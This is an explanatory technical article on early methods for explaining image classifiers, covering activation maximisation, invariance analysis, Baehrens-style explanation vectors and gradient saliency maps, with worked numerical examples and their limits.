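# Activation maximisation, adversarial examples and sensitivity analysis: early methods for explaining neural networks

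## The two questions these methods ask of a trained network

Activation maximisation, sensitivity analysis and layer-wise relevance propagation are techniques for finding out what a trained neural network has learned, or why it gave a particular answer. Research groups in Montreal, Berlin, Oxford, Wyoming and elsewhere developed them between 2009 and 2017, mostly on networks that classify images. In the same years, researchers at Google and elsewhere studied adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately altered slightly so that a network misclassifies them. The two lines of research share much of their mathematics.

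Such techniques matter in practice because a model can predict well for bad reasons. Samek, Wiegand and Müller (2017), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, retell the case of a pneumonia risk model that had learned that asthma patients with heart problems were much less likely to die of pneumonia than healthy people. The pattern was real, because doctors kept these patients under strict supervision, but a hospital that relied on the model would have had more deaths. Accuracy on test data does not reveal an error like this if the test data contain the same pattern, so someone has to look at what the model uses to make its predictions.

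### From features to class scores

A classifier is a function that takes a list of numbers, called features, and returns one number for each possible class. For example, a colour photograph of 100 by 100 pixels has 30,000 features, because each pixel has three numbers for red, green and blue (Hanada, 2026, *Deep Learning for Physicists*). The number returned for a class is its class score, which many papers call a logit, and the classifier predicts the class with the highest score. If there are only two classes, one score is enough, and the decision depends on whether it is above a threshold.

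A neural network computes these scores in layers. A layer consists of units, or artificial neurons, and each unit has an activation, which is a single number. To compute it, the network multiplies every activation in the layer below by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant called the bias, and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the total. A very common choice for that function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero:

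activation = max(0, w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b)

Without the nonlinear step, a stack of layers would amount to one large weighted sum, and each feature's weight would show its importance. With ReLUs, the network usually still behaves like a weighted sum within a small region of possible inputs, but the weights differ from region to region, which causes most of the difficulty in explaining its predictions.

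Class scores can be any size and can be negative. To turn them into probabilities, most classifiers apply the softmax function, which raises the number e to the power of each score and divides by the total:

p₁ = exp(s₁) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + exp(s₃) + …)

Softmax turns scores of 2, 1 and 0 for three classes into probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Scores of 12, 11 and 10 give the same probabilities, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. The probability of "boat" can therefore rise while its score stays the same, because the other scores have fallen. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) used class scores for this reason in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. Other researchers used the probability, so it is worth checking which of the two a given method explains.

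### The input gradient

Suppose a network has two features, x₁ and x₂, a hidden layer of two ReLU units, h₁ and h₂, and one class score, s:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + 2x₂ − 1)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ − 3x₂)

s = 2h₁ + 4h₂

For the input x₁ = 2, x₂ = 1, the first unit has activation 3. The sum in the second unit is −1, so its activation is 0, and the class score is 6. If x₂ rises from 1 to 1.1, the score rises by 0.4 to 6.4, which is four times the change in x₂. Raising x₁ by 0.1 instead adds 0.2 to the score, twice the change in x₁. These two rates are the partial derivatives of the score, and together they form the input gradient (2, 4) at this input.

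The gradient can vary considerably between inputs. At x₁ = 4, x₂ = 1, the second unit is also active, the score is 14 and the gradient is (6, −8). A small increase in x₂ now lowers the score, whereas it raised the score at the earlier input with the same weights.

With two features, we can find the gradient by changing each one slightly in turn. This would be very slow for a photograph, so we use backpropagation instead, which applies the chain rule for derivatives from the output back to the input. In the example, the score changes by 2 for each unit of change in h₁ and by 4 for each unit of change in h₂. A ReLU with a positive sum passes the derivative back unchanged. One with a negative sum passes back zero, since a small change in its input does not alter its output. At the first input, only h₁ contributes to the gradient, and multiplying its factor of 2 by its weights, 1 and 2, gives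 (2, 4). At the second input, both h₁ and h₂ contribute, so we add their contributions to get 2×1 + 4×1 = 6 for x₁ and 2×2 − 4×3 = −8 for x₂.

One such backward pass gives all the partial derivatives at once, however many features there are. In *Automatic differentiation in machine learning*, Baydin and colleagues (2015) report that it typically takes two to three times as much computation as the function itself, and always less than six times. They timed a function with 50 variables and found that, compared with evaluating the function once, the backward method took about twice as long and nudging the variables took nearly 29 times as long. By comparison, a standard input image of the period, 224 pixels square, has 50,176 pixels. Several people invented the method independently, and a 1986 paper by Rumelhart and colleagues made it famous as a way to train networks.

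### Changing the weights or changing the input

Gradient descent trains a network using the gradient of a loss with respect to the weights and biases. The trainer chooses the loss, commonly the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. Backpropagation computes how the loss would change with each weight and bias. The training program then moves all of them a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over many examples.

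After training, these methods keep the weights fixed and vary the input, at least hypothetically, whereas training varies the weights. Cho (2025), in the lecture notes *Machine Learning*, uses the linear classifier to show how closely the two procedures correspond. Both can be carried out by differentiating the score. If the score is a weighted sum of features, its derivative with respect to a weight is the feature that the weight multiplies, and its derivative with respect to a feature is the weight. Changing the input is a natural experiment for someone studying a finished classifier, although, as Cho points out, it is the opposite of what someone building a classifier wants, since their task is to get the right answer for the input as given.

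Researchers can use the gradient in several ways. In gradient ascent, they compute the gradient, add a small multiple of it to the input, and repeat from the new input. In the example above, one step from (2, 1) with a multiplier of 0.1 leads to (2.2, 1.4) and raises the class score from 6 to 8. The score in that network can keep rising indefinitely, so in practice the search needs some limit on the input, and the choice of limit has a large effect on the resulting images. One fast method of producing adversarial examples instead takes a single step that makes the network's answer worse. Researchers can also leave the input unchanged and use the gradient to identify the features to which the output is most sensitive. Layer-wise relevance propagation also leaves the input unchanged, but it passes the score itself back through the layers instead of a derivative.

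### Interpretation and explanation

These methods answer different questions, which the literature has not always distinguished. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) defines an interpretation as a mapping from an abstract concept, such as the class an output unit represents, into a domain that people can make sense of. It defines an explanation as the collection of features in such a domain that contributed to the decision on one given example. An image of what a network treats as a typical boat is therefore an interpretation, while a heatmap, which marks how much each pixel of a particular photograph contributed to the answer "boat", is an explanation.

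Both definitions depend on features that mean something to the reader, such as pixels or words, and not the coordinates of an abstract vector space. Some features fall in between. For example, *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2020) explains a network's prediction of concrete's strength partly by how much blast furnace slag it contains, which is informative only to people who know about concrete. Both definitions also concern what Montavon, Samek and Müller call functional understanding, which relates a network's outputs to its inputs without describing the mechanism that connects them.

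These terms are not standard. The earlier paper *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Montavon, Bach and colleagues, 2015) used "interpretation" for single predictions, and many authors now speak of global and local methods instead.

Suppose a network correctly labels a photograph of a lawn mower on grass, and someone wants to know whether the grass affected the label. In *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016) point out that the photograph alone cannot show what the "lawn mower" unit has learned, because the mower and grass appear together. They therefore synthesised an image from scratch to excite that unit. The image contained grass, which is reasonable evidence that the network has learned grass as part of the context of lawn mowers.

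This answers the question about the concept but not the one about the photograph. The wheels and handle may have produced nearly all of the photograph's score, with the grass adding a little. Or the mower may be half hidden behind a shed, and the grass may have made the difference. The synthesised image would be the same in both cases because it was made without the photograph. Samek, Montavon and colleagues therefore judge such prototypes to be "of little use" for learning which features of a given example speak for or against the output. A heatmap of the photograph, in turn, does not answer the question about the concept. If it showed that grass raised this photograph's score, that would not mean grass raises the score for mowers in general, and the heatmap would not reveal the stranger images that might score even higher.

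The same gap appears in a much simpler setting. In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) trained a classifier on points in a plane, where one class filled a right-angled triangle. Across the whole dataset, the two coordinates are equally important. Near either of the triangle's two shorter sides, however, the prediction depends almost entirely on one coordinate, which differs between the two sides. The prediction depends on both coordinates only along the hypotenuse and at the corners. That the coordinates matter equally is true of the classifier as a whole, but it would mislead anyone who applied it to a point near a short side.

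The same calculation can nevertheless serve both purposes. Simonyan and colleagues trained a network on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes and used the gradient of the class score in two ways. They started from a blank image and repeatedly adjusted it along the gradient to raise the score, which produced a picture of the class. They also computed the gradient once for a given photograph and ranked its pixels by the size of their derivatives.

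### What each group wanted to know

Six lines of work carry most of the history, and their authors had different aims.

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, asked what a unit in any layer of a deep network computes, and wanted to see the answer as an image. Baehrens and colleagues asked why a model gave a particular label to a single instance, and which features most influenced that label.

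In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) asked why many kinds of classifiers fail on inputs that differ only slightly from ones they classify correctly. Despite the title, they did not propose a way to explain predictions. Their work belongs to this history because it uses the same input gradient, and because a theory of why small changes flip a decision affects how much to trust explanations that rely on small changes.

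Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) asked in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* what differences remain between computer and human vision. In the 2016 paper with the lawn mower, Nguyen and co-workers asked what each unit has learned to detect.

In *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) asked which pixels of a given image contribute to its classification, how much, and whether for or against. They wanted to divide the classification score itself among the pixels, whereas a gradient gives only the score's rate of change. Many rules for doing this satisfy the conditions they set, and researchers at first chose rules largely by heuristics. Later in 2015, Montavon, Bach and colleagues asked whether a mathematical theory could justify these rules.

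## 2009: finding the input that most excites a unit

A first-layer unit in an image network has one weight for each pixel, so researchers can view its weights as an image. These images, called filters, are often easy to interpret. In networks trained on handwritten digits, many look like pen strokes. In networks trained on photographs, many look like small patches of stripes (Gabor filters), which respond to edges. A third-layer unit, however, has one weight for each second-layer unit. These weights do not correspond to pixels, so researchers cannot view them as an image in the same way.

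Erhan and colleagues wanted an efficient way to picture these deeper units as well, one that would work on many kinds of network. Running a whole dataset through the network and keeping the images that most excite a unit is simple, but it is unclear how many images to keep, what they have in common, and which part of each one matters. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, give the example of a unit that responds to a picture of a bird on a branch, where the bird or the branch could be responsible. Erhan and colleagues therefore searched among all possible inputs instead of only existing images, and called this activation maximisation.

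Neuroscientists had long described brain cells by the stimulus that makes them fire most. Berkes and Wiskott (2006), in *On the Analysis and Interpretation of Inhomogeneous Quadratic Forms as Receptive Fields*, had computed such stimuli for a simpler family of functions. The 2009 report extended the idea to any network with a computable gradient.

### The search

The method looks for

x* = the input x that maximises h(x), subject to ‖x‖ = ρ

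Here h(x) is the unit's activation, which they took to be the weighted sum plus bias, before the nonlinear function is applied. The norm ‖x‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values, and ρ is a fixed number. The constraint stops the search from raising the activation just by making the pixel values larger.

The search starts from an image whose pixels are each drawn at random between 0 and 1. The program takes one step of gradient ascent on the activation, then rescales the image to the average norm of the images in the dataset, because the step usually changes the norm. It repeats this process until the activation nearly stops rising. The experimenter has to choose the step size, but one value worked best for all the units in a layer. The pixels of the result can fall outside the 0 to 1 range of the digit images. Erhan and co-workers tried restricting them to that range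 and got worse pictures.

For a linear unit, we can find the answer without a search. Suppose the weights are 3 and 4 and the norm must be 10. Leaving out the bias, the input (10, 0) gives an activation of 30, (0, 10) gives 40, and (6, 8) gives 50, which is the maximum. In general, the weighted sum equals ‖w‖ × ρ × cos(angle), where the angle is the one between the input and the weight vector w. The cosine is largest when the angle is zero, so

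x* = ρ w / ‖w‖

which is the weight vector itself, rescaled. A first-layer unit's weighted sum is linear in the pixels, so activation maximisation reproduces the filter that researchers were already looking at. In this sense it extends the old pictures to deeper layers.

Deeper units can have several peaks. The two-feature network from the previous section had the class score

s = 2 max(0, x₁ + 2x₂ − 1) + 4 max(0, x₁ − 3x₂)

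With the norm fixed at 10, a search from (8.9, 4.5) stops at about (4.5, 8.9), where the score is 42.7, because any small move along the circle lowers the score. A search from (7.1, −7.1) stops at about (3.2, −9.5), where the score is 126.5. Even in this tiny network, the result depends on where the search starts. For such cases, Erhan and colleagues suggested averaging the results, keeping the one with the highest activation, or showing them all.

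### Two other ways to picture a unit

They compared activation maximisation with two other techniques. The first, also new, works only on networks that can generate images, such as a deep belief network. A deep belief network is a stack of layers trained as a probability model. Each unit switches on or off at random, with a probability that depends on the units connected to it. To picture one unit, they clamped its value at 1. They then alternately resampled the other units in its layer and the units in the layer below, before sampling downwards through the remaining layers to the pixels. Each sample is an image the model might generate when that unit is on, and averaging many samples gives a single picture.

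Bayes' rule connects this to activation maximisation:

P(unit on | x) = P(x | unit on) × P(unit on) / P(x)

Activation maximisation looks for the image x that maximises the left-hand side, P(unit on | x), since this probability rises with the unit's activation. Clamped sampling draws images from P(x | unit on). If nearly all of that distribution lies close to one image, both methods return that image. Otherwise they can differ, partly because of the division by P(x). An image that is very rare overall, but somewhat less rare when the unit is on, can be the result of the search even though sampling would almost never produce it.

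Honglak Lee and co-workers published the other technique in 2008. It pictures a second-layer unit by taking the filters of the first-layer units most strongly connected to it, multiplying each by its connection weight, and adding them up. For a third-layer unit, the user repeats the procedure with the second-layer pictures. This is quick, but the user has to decide how many filters to keep, and the sum ignores the weaker connections and the nonlinear functions between the layers.

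A short calculation shows how this relates to the gradient. Suppose a second-layer unit has weights v₁, v₂, … to first-layer units whose filters are w₁, w₂, …, and the first layer uses the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. By the chain rule, the gradient of the second-layer activation is

v₁ d₁ w₁ + v₂ d₂ w₂ + …

where each d is the slope of the sigmoid at that unit's current input. If the slopes are all about equal, the gradient points in the same direction as the weighted sum of filters. If some first-layer units are saturated, meaning that they are on a flat part of the curve, their slopes are close to zero and their filters drop out of the gradient. Activation maximisation recomputes the slopes at every step, so it takes account of this, while the sum of filters does not.

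### Digits and small patches

Erhan and colleagues tested the methods on two datasets. One had 2.5 million images of handwritten digits, 28 pixels square, made by randomly distorting the standard MNIST collection. The other had 100,000 patches of natural images, 12 pixels square. They trained a deep belief network and a stacked denoising autoencoder on each. In the autoencoder, each layer learns to reconstruct its input from a copy with some values corrupted. The pictures the methods produced for digits came from networks trained without labels, but the group reported similar observations after training with labels.

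The pictures became more complex in higher layers. Some third-layer units in the digit networks produced shapes resembling digits. On natural patches, the autoencoder had units that detected corners in its second and third layers. Someone comparing the two networks by their first-layer filters alone might have dismissed the deep belief network, whose filters looked poor, but the new pictures showed clear edge and grating detectors in its second layer.

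They ran each search from nine random starting images, and most runs ended in roughly the same pattern, with similar activations. This surprised them because a third-layer unit's activation is a complicated function of the pixels, and they had expected many separate peaks. They concluded that either they had been consistently lucky or such units, at least in these networks, tend to have one dominant peak. The similar results make it unlikely that the pictures were accidents of the starting noise, but nine runs cannot rule out a narrow peak that random starts rarely reach.

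They also checked whether each unit's pattern excited the other units, by feeding it into the network and recording the responses of all the units under study. They scaled the responses so that units that respond to almost everything would not dominate. The strongest responses were mostly those of units to their own patterns. This is good evidence that the search finds something particular to each unit, but the patterns may be less specific in larger classifiers. Nguyen and colleagues report that an image made to excite the output for "hartebeest" also tends to excite the output for "impala", a similar-looking antelope, and can excite it more strongly. One remedy is to maximise the softmax probability, which also depends on the other classes' scores.

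The three methods produced pictures with many features in common. On digits, the average of the clamped samples almost always looked like a whole digit, or like two digits on top of each other. Activation maximisation gave the sharpest patterns, and the sum of filters seemed to show only parts of them. The patterns from activation maximisation often looked like parts of images. The group thought these might represent a single unit more accurately, because a sampled digit also reflects all the other units that are on. The group judged all of this by eye, with no objective measure for comparing the methods, and controlled tests of such pictures on people came only years later.

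### The failure on larger patches

When the natural image patches were enlarged from 12 by 12 to 20 by 20 pixels, the searches no longer converged to a single best pattern. Clamped sampling also failed, because the samples for one unit fell into many different groups and their average was no longer meaningful. Erhan and colleagues suspected that the methods had worked earlier only because digits and tiny patches are simple data, and they doubted that a higher-layer unit would have a simple picture once images became large. They were more hopeful about convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position in an image.

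In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning* (2011), Le, Ranzato and colleagues at Stanford and Google used the search on much larger images. They trained a nine-layer network with a billion connections on 10 million unlabelled frames from YouTube videos, each 200 pixels square. Each unit connected only to a small region of the layer below, and units did not share filters across positions. The best single unit separated faces from other images with 81.7% accuracy, compared with 64.8% for always answering "no face". Searching for the input of norm 1 that most excited this unit produced a recognisable face.

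That result shows that the method can work on images far larger than 20 by 20. The unit may still have more than one peak, and the group noted that the search can get stuck on a local one. They also looked at the 48 test images that excited the unit most, and these supported the same conclusion. Other researchers soon applied the search to the class scores of large photograph classifiers, where it often produced unrecognisable noise unless they added an image prior, a preference for images that look natural.

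### Invariance

Even a search that reliably finds the input that most excites a unit leaves out much of what the unit does. Activation maximisation could return the same picture for a unit that responds to a particular face in a particular place and for one that responds to any face at any size. These units differ in their invariances, the changes to an input that leave the activation nearly the same. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) objected that the 2009 method gives no information about invariances and needs a careful choice of starting image. The second objection fits the failure on 20 by 20 patches better than it fits the nine runs on smaller ones.

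The objection about invariance was older than the method. Berkes and Wiskott had pointed out in 2006 that a best stimulus is an incomplete description of a nonlinear unit, and had proposed a way to add to it. They studied units of the form

g(x) = ½ xᵀHx + fᵀx + c

in which H holds a weight for each pair of pixels, f a weight for each single pixel, and c is a constant. They first found the best input of fixed norm, x⁺. Strictly speaking, the unit usually has no invariances there, because at a peak the activation falls in every direction. But it may fall much more slowly in some directions than in others, as the ground does along a ridge. The second derivative measures how fast it falls. For a small move in direction w that keeps the norm at r, it is

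wᵀHw − (x⁺ᵀHx⁺ + fᵀx⁺) / r²

The second term is the same in every direction, so the unit is most invariant in the direction where wᵀHw is largest. To show an invariance, they moved away from the best input in that direction until the response fell below 80% of its maximum or they had turned 90 degrees, and made a film of the images along the way.

They tried this on units trained on 16 by 16 patches, many of which had a striped patch as their best input. One unit kept 99.6% of its response when the stripes were shifted sideways, even after 90 degrees, but changing their orientation reduced the response to below 80% after 55 degrees. A single picture of the stripes would not have shown either fact. They also compared the second derivatives with those of random functions of the same form, and found that 28% of the directions were significantly more invariant than expected by chance.

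They also warned that, in activation maximisation generally, the best input may be unlike anything the unit normally receives. Other inputs may then account for most of what the unit does in practice. One sign of this is an activation far outside the unit's usual range, which is easy to check.

In 2010 researchers at Stanford extended the approach to other networks. Their web page, *Visualization of optimal stimuli and invariances for Tiled Convolutional Neural Networks*, explains how they approximated a unit by a quadratic function around its best input, computing all the second derivatives numerically. One unit's best input was a striped patch, and its activation changed little when the patch was shifted, rotated or rescaled. The activation changed fastest when the two edges of the stripe rotated in opposite directions, so a strong response depended on the edges being parallel. The researchers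 also found that some units with random weights had best inputs that looked like gratings, but the invariant directions of these units were often messy. So a neat picture from activation maximisation is weak evidence that a unit has learned anything, at least in a network this shallow.

Second derivatives describe only the immediate surroundings of the peak. Zeiler and Fergus argued that the invariances of higher layers are far too complex for a quadratic approximation. For each feature, they instead showed nine strong responses to real images, with the parts of each image that caused the response. Tsai and Cox (2016), in *Characterizing Visual Representations within Convolutional Neural Networks*, later found support for the claim about complexity using synthetic images. They searched for inputs at set distances from a unit's best input that still excited it strongly. In networks with one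 convolutional layer, the invariances were mostly shifts of stripes, but with two layers they were already complicated changes of shape.

In *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks*, Cadena, Weis and colleagues (2018) searched for a batch of images at once, requiring each to excite the unit and all to differ from each other as much as possible. Even in early layers of the image classifier VGG-19, some units responded almost equally wherever the stripes were. A batch answers the objection about invariance better than a single image, but someone has to work out what the images have in common, the same difficulty that Erhan and co-workers had wanted to avoid when they looked for an alternative to dataset images.

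### Why the method cannot explain a single prediction

Even with these additions, activation maximisation does not explain why a network classified a particular photograph as it did, because, as with the synthesised lawn mower, the search never uses the photograph.

An obvious repair is to make the search stay close to the photograph. Montavon and colleagues consider adding a term that pulls the result towards a chosen input x₀, so that the search maximises

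s(x) − η ‖x − x₀‖²

where s is the class score and η sets the strength of the pull. With a small η, the result can still be far from the photograph. As η grows, the result converges to x₀, and the search simply returns the photograph that the user supplied.

The direction of the small movement is still informative, however. At the maximum, the gradient of s must equal 2η(x − x₀), so the result differs from x₀ by the gradient divided by 2η. In the two-feature network, the gradient at the input (2, 1) is (2, 4). With η = 10 the search ends at (2.1, 1.2), and with η = 1,000 it ends at (2.001, 1.002). The movement shrinks towards zero as η grows, but x₂ always moves twice as far as x₁ because the score is twice as sensitive to it. For single inputs, Montavon and co-workers therefore propose asking instead which features of x₀ make it representative of the class. The simplest way to answer this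 uses the gradient at x₀ directly, without a search.

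## 2009 to 2013: the gradient as an explanation of one prediction

In the same year that Erhan and colleagues searched for inputs that excite a unit, Baehrens and colleagues in Berlin and Tübingen proposed explaining the prediction for an existing input by the gradient at that input. They submitted the work to a journal in April 2009, and the journal published it in June 2010.

At the time, most tools for finding out which features matter gave one answer for a whole dataset. Feature selection methods, for example, pick the features that let a classifier predict well overall. Such a ranking can understate a feature that raises some predictions and lowers others, because the effects cancel. Of the common classifiers, the group thought only decision trees could explain individual decisions, since a reader can follow the tests that led to a label. They wanted similar explanations for any classifier,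 and they wanted to explain the label it gave even if that label was wrong. Feature selection, by contrast, is based on prediction error.

### Explanation vectors

Suppose there are two classes, and the model computes p(x), the probability that input x belongs to the positive class. The explanation vector of an input x₀ is the gradient of this probability:

η(x₀) = ∇p(x), evaluated at x = x₀

The gradient has one entry for each feature. A positive entry means that a small increase in the feature would raise the probability of the positive class, and a negative entry means that it would lower that probability. The entry's absolute value shows how fast the probability would change. Scoring features this way is a form of sensitivity analysis, which measures how strongly an output reacts to small changes in the input. It does not explain how the features produced the current prediction.

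The size of each derivative depends on the feature's units. The derivative for a length in millimetres is a tenth of the derivative for the same length in centimetres, so comparing derivatives makes sense only if the features have comparable scales. In their experiments on flowers and chemicals, the group first rescaled each feature using its mean and variance.

For more than two classes, they differentiated the probability that the input does not belong to its assigned class. This reverses the signs, so a positive entry means that increasing the feature would count against the assigned label.

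### Imitating a classifier that gives no probabilities

Many classifiers return only a label, or a number that is not a probability. A support vector machine, for example, computes a number whose sign determines the class. In a common version, this number falls back towards zero far from the training data, so its slope points the wrong way beyond the outer edge of the positive cluster. There, the number falls as an input moves even further from the negative class, as if the input were becoming more negative.

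For such cases, Baehrens and co-workers built a second classifier that imitates the first and has a usable gradient. They let the original classifier label a set of points xᵢ, and then estimated the probability of class c at any input x as

p(c | x) ≈ (sum of k(x − xᵢ) over the points labelled c) / (sum of k(x − xᵢ) over all points)

where k(z) = exp(−‖z‖² / 2σ²). This is a Parzen window estimate. Each point has a vote that fades with distance, and the width σ sets how quickly it fades. They chose the σ for which the imitation's labels disagreed least often with the original's. Because the original classifier supplies the labels, the supply of points for building the imitation is in principle unlimited, although a good imitation is harder to build when there are many features.

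The imitation depends only on the labels, so two classifiers that agree on every label receive identical explanations, even if they compute those labels in different ways.

### Flowers, digits and molecules

The first experiment used Fisher's data on 150 iris flowers, with the length and width of the petals and sepals as features. The task was to separate *Iris versicolor* from a combined class of *setosa* and *virginica*. The classifier labelled each flower using the four most similar of 100 training examples, and it misclassified 4 of the other 50 flowers. Its output jumps from one label to another, so it has no useful gradient, but the imitation provided one. The vectors showed that *setosa* differs from *versicolor* in having smaller petals, and *virginica* in having larger ones. A single ranking of features for the whole dataset could have put petal size first without showing that its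 effect has opposite directions for the two species.

In the second experiment, they trained a support vector machine to separate handwritten twos from eights, using 100 images of 16 by 16 pixels from the USPS collection. It made no errors on these images and misclassified 5% of 100 others. Its imitation disagreed with it on 2% of the test images. To make the vectors easier to read, the group edited digits in equal steps along each vector towards the other class, without recomputing the direction. In several cases, the edits added strokes that an eight has and a two lacks, so the vector can point to something absent from the image. Other twos also had to lose some ink. Some eights never became twos, perhaps because they lay deep inside the cluster of eights, and the results on test images were less clear. The group judged the pictures by eye, so the pictures illustrate the method more than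 they test it.

In the third experiment, the explanations could be compared with outside knowledge. The group used 6,512 compounds with results from the Ames test, a standard test of whether a chemical causes mutations. According to *vNN Web Server for ADMET Predictions*, 3,503 of the compounds were positive. Each compound's features were counts of 142 molecular substructures. The group trained a Gaussian process classifier, which computes probabilities directly and so did not need to be imitated, on 2,000 compounds and calculated explanation vectors for the other 4,512. The classifier's area under the ROC curve was 84%, meaning it would rank a random mutagenic compound above a random non-mutagenic one 84% of the time.

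Chemists already knew that ten substructures in the feature set tend to make compounds mutagenic and five counteract this, but the classifier had not received this information. When the group ranked all 142 features by their average derivative, nine of the ten toxic substructures came near the top, with a mean rank of 19. The exception, aromatic nitrosamine, ranked 81st. Very few compounds contained it, and too few of those were in the training set. The five detoxifying substructures had a mean rank of 138, almost at the bottom. The results held on ten other random splits of the data.

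Because this ranking summarises the whole dataset, it can hide differences between groups of compounds, such as steroids and non-steroids. An epoxide, a small ring with one oxygen atom, generally makes a compound mutagenic. Almost all the non-steroids containing an epoxide had positive derivatives for it, but nearly all the steroids containing one had derivatives just below zero. Toxicologists had described steroids as immune to the mutagenic effect of epoxides in 1983. Aliphatic nitrosamine, another toxic substructure, also seemed to have a weaker effect in steroids, and the group believed nobody had reported this before.

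The agreement with chemistry is encouraging, but it tests the classifier and the explanation method together, so a good explanation of a bad classifier would have failed the comparison. A derivative with respect to a count also needs careful interpretation, because a molecule can contain only a whole number of epoxides. The derivative can approximate the effect of adding a whole substructure only if the probability changes fairly steadily between one count and the next.

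### Where the vector vanishes or misleads

Baehrens and co-workers described several limits of their own method. One is that the gradient is zero where the probability reaches a maximum. In their example, three clusters lie in a row, with the middle cluster in one class and the outer two in the other. The gradient is zero at the centre of the middle cluster, even though the horizontal coordinate decides the class.

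Their remedy was to use the second derivatives, which they collected in the Hessian matrix. Suppose the probability of the outer class near the centre is 1 − exp(−x₁²). Both first derivatives are zero at x₁ = 0, but the Hessian is

( 2  0 )
( 0  0 )

The eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, 2, points along x₁, so x₁ is the coordinate that matters. It does not favour left or right, which is correct because moving either way leads to the other class. Berkes and Wiskott had used second derivatives at a maximum to find the directions in which a unit's response changes least, whereas here they are used to find the direction in which the response changes most.

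If the probability is flat around the input, the second derivatives are zero too and the remedy fails. Wider Parzen windows can help, because they let more distant points contribute. The group tried several widths on a support vector machine trained on points in a plane. The width that matched the classifier most closely gave nonzero vectors only along the class boundaries. A larger width also gave useful directions inside the regions, but too large a width made some vectors point the wrong way.

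Matching the classifier's labels may not determine the width σ. With one point labelled A at −1 and another labelled B at 1, the estimated probability of B at x is 1 / (1 + exp(−2x/σ²)), and every width assigns the same labels. At x = 0.5, the derivative of this probability is about 0.39 if σ is 1, but less than 0.000004 if σ is 0.25. A user who wants an informative vector has to choose the smoother imitation, though the original classifier's labels give no reason to prefer it.

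Far from the training data, the vectors can point in odd directions because a Gaussian process classifier's predicted probability returns to 0.5 there. At the outer edge of a negative region, the probability of the positive class therefore rises as the input moves away from all the data, including the positive examples. Because these vectors were very short, the group did not consider them an obstacle to finding the most influential features.

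Outliers are also a problem, since one unusual training example can distort the model and will change its gradient more than its prediction. The group suggested averaging the gradients over a small neighbourhood. SmoothGrad, a widely used method from 2017, similarly averages gradients over copies of the input with added noise. Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that averaging gradients with their signs kept gives exactly the gradient of a smoothed version of the model. As with wide Parzen windows, the clearer explanation therefore describes a slightly different function from the original model.

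### Saturation

Explanation vectors also become short wherever a model is nearly certain. Many two-class models compute a score s and convert it into a probability with the logistic function, p = 1 / (1 + exp(−s)). By the chain rule,

∇p = p(1 − p) ∇s

At a score of 0, p is 0.5 and the factor p(1 − p) is 0.25. At a score of 6, p is about 0.9975 and the factor is about 0.0025. Because of this effect, called saturation, the explanation vector shrinks a hundredfold even if the score is just as sensitive to the features as before.

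In the two-feature network from the first section, the input (0.5, 0.5) has a score of 1 and the input (2, 1) has a score of 6. The gradient of the score is (2, 4) at both. If a logistic function follows, the gradient of the probability is about (0.39, 0.79) at the first input and (0.005, 0.01) at the second. The second feature is twice as influential as the first in both cases, so this kind of saturation preserves the ranking of features for a single input, but it distorts comparisons between inputs. An average over many inputs, such as the ranking of the 142 chemical features, depends mostly on the inputs with uncertain predictions.

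The Gaussian process model in the chemical experiment has a similar shrinking factor, along with a term for how its uncertainty varies between inputs. If the model was confident that most steroids are harmless, the shrinking factor would make their derivatives small for every substructure. The factor is always positive, so it cannot by itself have made the epoxide derivatives negative. But shrinkage alone could produce the weaker effect for aliphatic nitrosamine, so that finding is less certain.

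### Class images and saliency maps

Simonyan and colleagues at Oxford applied both activation maximisation and the gradient at a single input to a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The correct class was among the network's five most probable classes for about 82% of the validation images.

To picture a class, they looked for the image I that maximises

S_c(I) − λ‖I‖²

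where S_c is the score for class c. Erhan and co-workers had fixed the norm of the image. Here the norm can change, but a larger one costs more, at a rate set by λ. If the score is a weighted sum of the pixels with weights w, the solution is w/(2λ), which is the weight vector at a different brightness, as in the earlier method. Simonyan and co-workers added the average training image to the result, since they had subtracted it from the training images. Because the network had learned from labels, they knew which output unit stood for each class, whereas Le and colleagues had needed labelled pictures to find their face unit. The images were recognisable, and a single image often combined several aspects of the class's appearance. The penalty on the norm is a weak image prior, since it limits the pixel values without requiring neighbouring pixels to fit together.

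For a given photograph I₀, they approximated the score near I₀ by a weighted sum:

S_c(I) ≈ wᵀI + b, where w is the gradient of S_c at I₀

They then treated the sizes of the entries of w as measures of pixel importance, as one can with a true weighted sum. Each pixel has three derivatives, for red, green and blue, and they kept the largest absolute value. These values, displayed as a picture, form a saliency map, which takes only one backward pass to compute. For their published examples, they averaged the maps from ten cropped and mirrored versions of each photograph.

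"Deep Inside Convolutional Networks" credits Baehrens and colleagues with a similar technique, but its saliency maps differ in two ways. They use the gradient of the class score instead of the probability, and they discard the gradient's sign. A bright pixel in the map means that the score is sensitive to that pixel in the image, but the map does not show whether brightening the pixel would raise or lower the score.

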